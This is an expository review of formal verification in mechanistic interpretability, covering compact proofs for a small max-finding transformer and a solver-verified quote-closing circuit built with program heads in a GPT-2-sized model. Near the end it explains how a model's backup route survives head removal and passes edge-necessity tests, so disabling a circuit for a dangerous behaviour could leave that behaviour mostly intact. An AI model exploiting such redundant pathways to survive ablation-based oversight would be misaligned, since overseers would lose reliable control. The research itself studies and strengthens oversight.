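Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee over a model's whole input domain. Their softmax transformer for finding the largest of four numbers has one attention head, no feed-forward layer and no layer normalisation. As the first section described, running it on all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ operations. They used what they knew about the model to look for shorter proofs. Each proof strategy combines a computation that turns the model's weights into an accuracy figure with a general argument that, for any weights, the true accuracy is at least that high. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations in its computation.

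One strategy uses the fact that attention outputs are weighted averages. The model reads its answer from the last position. For the input [12, 50, 30, 20], the verifier considers simpler inputs that keep the maximum, 50, and the last number, 20, but contain at most one other number, such as [12, 50, 12, 20] and [30, 50, 30, 20]. If the model is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. The verifier therefore checks only about $64^3$ combinations of three numbers instead of $64^4$ inputs. The proof is about four million times shorter and guarantees 95.3% accuracy, compared with the true average of 99.92%. With five numbers per input, each simpler input would still contain at most three distinct values.

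Going below $64^3$ requires knowing what determines where the head attends. The attention score for a number depends almost entirely on that number's size. In the matrix that compares queries with keys, the component that represents size is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The verifier can therefore group all numbers well below the maximum and make a single worst-case assumption for the whole group.

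| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Group the smaller numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Same, with a simplified query-key matrix | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Same, with a cheaper error bound for that matrix | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

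The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are correct. Across 102 proof strategies and 151 models, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of these parameters unexplained, though Gross and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Among proofs of similar length that treated the query-key matrix as having a single component, the guarantees were better for models in which this assumption was closer to the truth.

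The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. An explanation leaves out weights that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst case for how the resulting errors combine. For instance, 100 independent errors of ±0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers.

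Unique-hard attention might limit part of this problem. In these models, the scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 1.24, so errors below 0.6 in each score could not change which position is selected and so would not affect the output. Under softmax, the same errors change every attention weight. Errors in the value and output matrices would still affect the output, however, and Gross and colleagues did not test hard attention.

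*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a feed-forward layer. Earlier work had explained most of a transformer that adds numbers modulo a fixed value, but treated this layer as a black box. The paper explains how the layer computes its output and supports the explanation with a formal proof. The model is still small and has one exactly defined task.

### Four properties of a circuit

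In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani changes the model until a solver can handle part of it, rather than finding a better argument about a softmax model. The claims concern a circuit $C$ with a set of edges $E$, a domain $D$ of inputs, and a short list of candidate tokens. In the quote-closing task, the candidates are a single and a double quote. The circuit's decision $d(C, x)$ is the candidate with the highest logit, the raw score a model gives each token before turning scores into probabilities. A reference program $P$ specifies the right answer.

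| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | for every $x$ in $D$: $d(C,x) = P(x)$ |
| Invariance | if $x$ and $x'$ in $D$ differ only in ways irrelevant to the task: $d(C,x) = d(C,x')$ |
| Edge necessity | for every edge $e$ in $E$, some $x$ in $D$ has $d(C,x) \neq d(C \text{ without } e,\, x)$ |
| Robustness | for every $x$ in $D$, changing each entry of the final vector by at most $\epsilon$ leaves the decision the same |

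The properties overlap. If the circuit always agrees with the reference program, and that program ignores the irrelevant differences, then the circuit is also invariant to them. Edge necessity rules out individual edges that the circuit doesn't need, but the circuit can still contain a group of edges whose effects cancel out.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a circuit that computes the exclusive or of $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so each is necessary, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. A circuit can therefore pass the edge test and still contain parts that contribute nothing to an explanation.

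### From 113,000 conditions per edge to 31,000

Somani first worked with a transformer that had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It learned two tasks, closing quotes and choosing the right kind of closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit had three edges and the bracket circuit had six, and the solver verified all four properties for both.

These models use BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation, which made the proofs fragile. In a second model with the same design, the verifier could not determine whether the model was robust for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even for changes of 0.001 per entry. It found no wrong decisions. These results were inconclusive because the proof tracked one linear piece of the normalisation function, and the range of possible changes crossed into another. A model trained without any normalisation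 passed at every size of change tested.

The next change removed the products of queries and keys. A program head selects positions with a fixed rule about tokens and their places in the text, such as "the latest quote mark". The prompt therefore determines the selection, and once the selection is known, the head's value and output matrices act as a linear map. Somani searched for rules in a restricted language and accepted those that preserved every task decision on the domain, even if they did not copy the old attention pattern exactly. The rules of Hayes and colleagues instead aim to match that pattern approximately.

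Each step made the solver's work easier, as the number of conditions per edge shows:

| Version of the quote circuit | Conditions per edge | All four properties verified |
|---|---|---|
| With BandNorm | 113,000 | no, robustness unresolved |
| Without normalisation | 66,000 | yes |
| With program heads | 31,000 | yes |

The top two circuits have the same five edges. Somani extracted the last circuit again after installing the programs, so only the per-edge figures are comparable.

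After installing a program in the small model, Somani retrained the model to repair its behaviour. It could then do the task again, but it bypassed the program, and removing the program had no effect. Penalising this bypass moved the mechanism to another head. Somani got circuits that depended on their programs only after using a training objective that suppressed the heads both jointly and separately, and adding another program for the newly recruited head.

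### Searching for an exact circuit in a larger model

Somani started with the version of the GPT-2 small-sized model that used sparsemax and piecewise-linear neurons, then trained it for another 5,000 steps while gradually replacing all 25 layer normalisations with fixed linear maps. This replacement raised the loss by only 0.0087.

Somani then looked for a circuit for each task in this model, choosing circuits on one set of prompts and testing them once on new prompts. The new prompts were then added to the selection set for the next round.

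| Round | Prompts for selection | Quote circuit on new prompts | Bracket circuit on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| B | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| C | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

These circuits are excellent by ordinary standards, but a single wrong decision is enough to make a proof of equivalence fail. In round C, the quote circuit had 17 edges and made one error. The bracket circuit made no errors, but only because it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so it explained almost nothing about where the behaviour came from.

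The two tasks need the same algorithm, which is to find the opening mark and copy its type, so the difference must come from how this model distributed the computation across its heads. A bracket circuit that leaves out many small contributions can be correct on almost every input but fail when the two candidates have nearly equal logits. So in the last round, Somani chose circuits by their smallest margin between the candidates.

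Hadad and colleagues found the same weakness of sampling in small image classifiers. They looked for circuits whose outputs stay close to the full model's over a whole neighbourhood of each input. Circuits chosen by testing samples met this standard in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. When a verifier checked each removal of a component during the search, all the circuits met the standard and were similar in size to those found by sampling, but the search took 3 to 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

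Even an exact circuit in Somani's model would have been too hard to encode if it used ordinary attention, because each query-key score sums products over vectors from a 768-dimensional stream. After these failures, Somani built a verifiable circuit instead of continuing to search for one.

### Replacing the head and preventing a bypass

The construction's domain was the 1,280 prompts from round C, half with single quotes and half with double quotes. Programs replaced two attention heads from the quote circuit, head 11 in layer 7 and head 0 in layer 9. Retraining the whole model again failed to make it depend on the programs. The model eventually got every prompt right, but removing both programs together still changed none of its decisions.

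This happened because most of the bypass already existed before the replacement. When both heads were removed from the model at that stage, it still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so retraining only had to extend the bypass to the other 24.

Somani then froze everything except the value and output matrices of the program heads. These matrices have no effect when the heads are off, so without the heads the model computes exactly the same thing before and after training. The design therefore guarantees, without an experiment, that training cannot create a new bypass. But the existing backup route remains.

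The adjustment was enough to get all 1,280 decisions right, both in the full model and in the circuit alone. Perplexity on web text rose from 24.7 to 25.6. The head in layer 9 turned out to be unnecessary, and the final circuit is a chain of three edges:

$$\text{embedding} \to \text{first feed-forward layer} \to \text{program head in layer 7} \to \text{logits}$$

It has the same broad outline as the quote-closing circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model.

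### The proof over 1,280 prompts

The verifier checks one prompt at a time. The prompt determines which positions the program head selects. The verifier then uses exact fractions to work out whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, which determines which of the neuron's two linear cases applies. The rest of the circuit is plain arithmetic. The run took 66.61 seconds, about 16 to prepare the circuit and 51 to check the prompts. The solver spent no measurable time searching.

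The circuit agreed with the reference program on all 1,280 prompts and passed the invariance check. Removing any edge changed the decision on 640 prompts, half the total. This is expected for a chain, because a cut anywhere stops information about the quote from reaching the logits. If the circuit then gives the same answer every time, it is wrong on exactly one of the two types of quote.

Robustness needs a formula, because it concerns infinitely many vectors. Without a final normalisation, the logit of token $t$ is a linear function of the final vector $r$, namely $u_t \cdot r + b_t$. If the circuit chooses $y$ over $t$ by a margin $m$, the largest change per entry that the decision can withstand is

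$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the entries of $u_y - u_t$. For example, let $r = (0.4, -0.1, 0.2)$, let the weights be $(1, 0.5, -1)$ for a single quote and $(0, 1.5, 1)$ for a double quote, and let both constants be zero. The logits are 0.15 and 0.05, so the circuit chooses the single quote with a margin of 0.1. The difference between the weights is $(1, -1, -2)$, whose absolute values sum to 4. The radius is therefore $0.1/4 = 0.025$.

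The worst change lowers the first entry and raises the other two. If each entry changes by 0.02, the margin shrinks by $4 \times 0.02 = 0.08$ and the decision stays the same. If each changes by 0.03, the margin falls to −0.02 and the circuit outputs the double quote.

The circuit met the target radius of 0.01 on all 1,280 prompts, with a minimum of 0.0151 and a median of 0.0226. The radius applies to changes in the circuit's last vector, after all its layers have run. A reworded prompt could move that vector much further, so the result does not guarantee how the circuit behaves on similar prompts.

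### What the result leaves open

The theorem is about a circuit that Somani constructed, so it does not show how the original model closed quotes, and the program in layer 7 need not resemble what the original head did. The theorem also does not cover the rest of the modified model, which Somani checked by running it on the same prompts. It compares only two tokens, so the circuit might give a third token a higher logit than either quote mark.

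The backup route matters more for safety. The modified model still makes 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correctly with its two program heads switched off. If these heads handled a dangerous behaviour, it would continue on 98% of these prompts after they were switched off, even though every edge of the circuit had passed the necessity test. The test measures how removing an edge affects the circuit, not what the whole model can do without that edge. Removing the whole circuit that Somani originally selected, rather than just the two heads, leaves 710 correct decisions, or about 55%.

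The solver also found a counterexample outside the domain, in a very short synthetic input from an earlier test set. Somani does not claim that the circuit works beyond the 1,280 prompts, and this input shows that it can fail outside them. Somani leaves the same construction for brackets to future work.

### What a proof adds to running the prompts

Running the circuit on each of the 1,280 listed prompts and comparing the two answers settles functional equivalence without a solver, apart from possible rounding errors. Somani acknowledges this and argues that verification also provides the edge and invariance results, the robustness radii and exact arithmetic. But on a finite list, running the circuit would settle invariance too, and three more runs per prompt, each with one edge removed, would settle edge necessity. Only the robustness results go beyond enumeration, and they come from the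 formula. The proof by Gross and colleagues goes further beyond enumeration, since it guarantees accuracy over millions of inputs without running the model on them.

A solver is more useful when a proposed explanation covers inputs that nobody has listed. In another experiment, Somani trained a small network to imitate quote and bracket circuits derived from OpenAI's sparse models, then searched for short programs that describe them. Both programs matched all the examples used to find them. The solver confirmed the bracket program over the whole bounded domain but found a counterexample to the quote program. On the three-token input `! " !`, the program gave a double quote and the circuit gave a single one.

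Checking prompts one by one is also impractical for a large domain. At about 0.04 seconds each, the $32^{10}$ inputs from the previous section would take 1.4 million years. The GPT-2-size circuit may allow a shortcut that Somani does not try. Its feed-forward layer works on each position separately, so if the program head always selected a single position, the circuit's output would depend only on that position and the token there. With 50 tokens that can open a quote and 1,024 positions, there would be about 51,000 cases. Checking them would take roughly 35 minutes and cover prompts of any content up to 1,024 tokens long.

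The remaining step would be to prove that the head's rule always selects the quote mark that the reference program would use. This proof would compare two short programs and involve no learned weights. With a softmax head, the proof could not be separated from the weights in this way, because every token in the prompt would contribute to the head's output.
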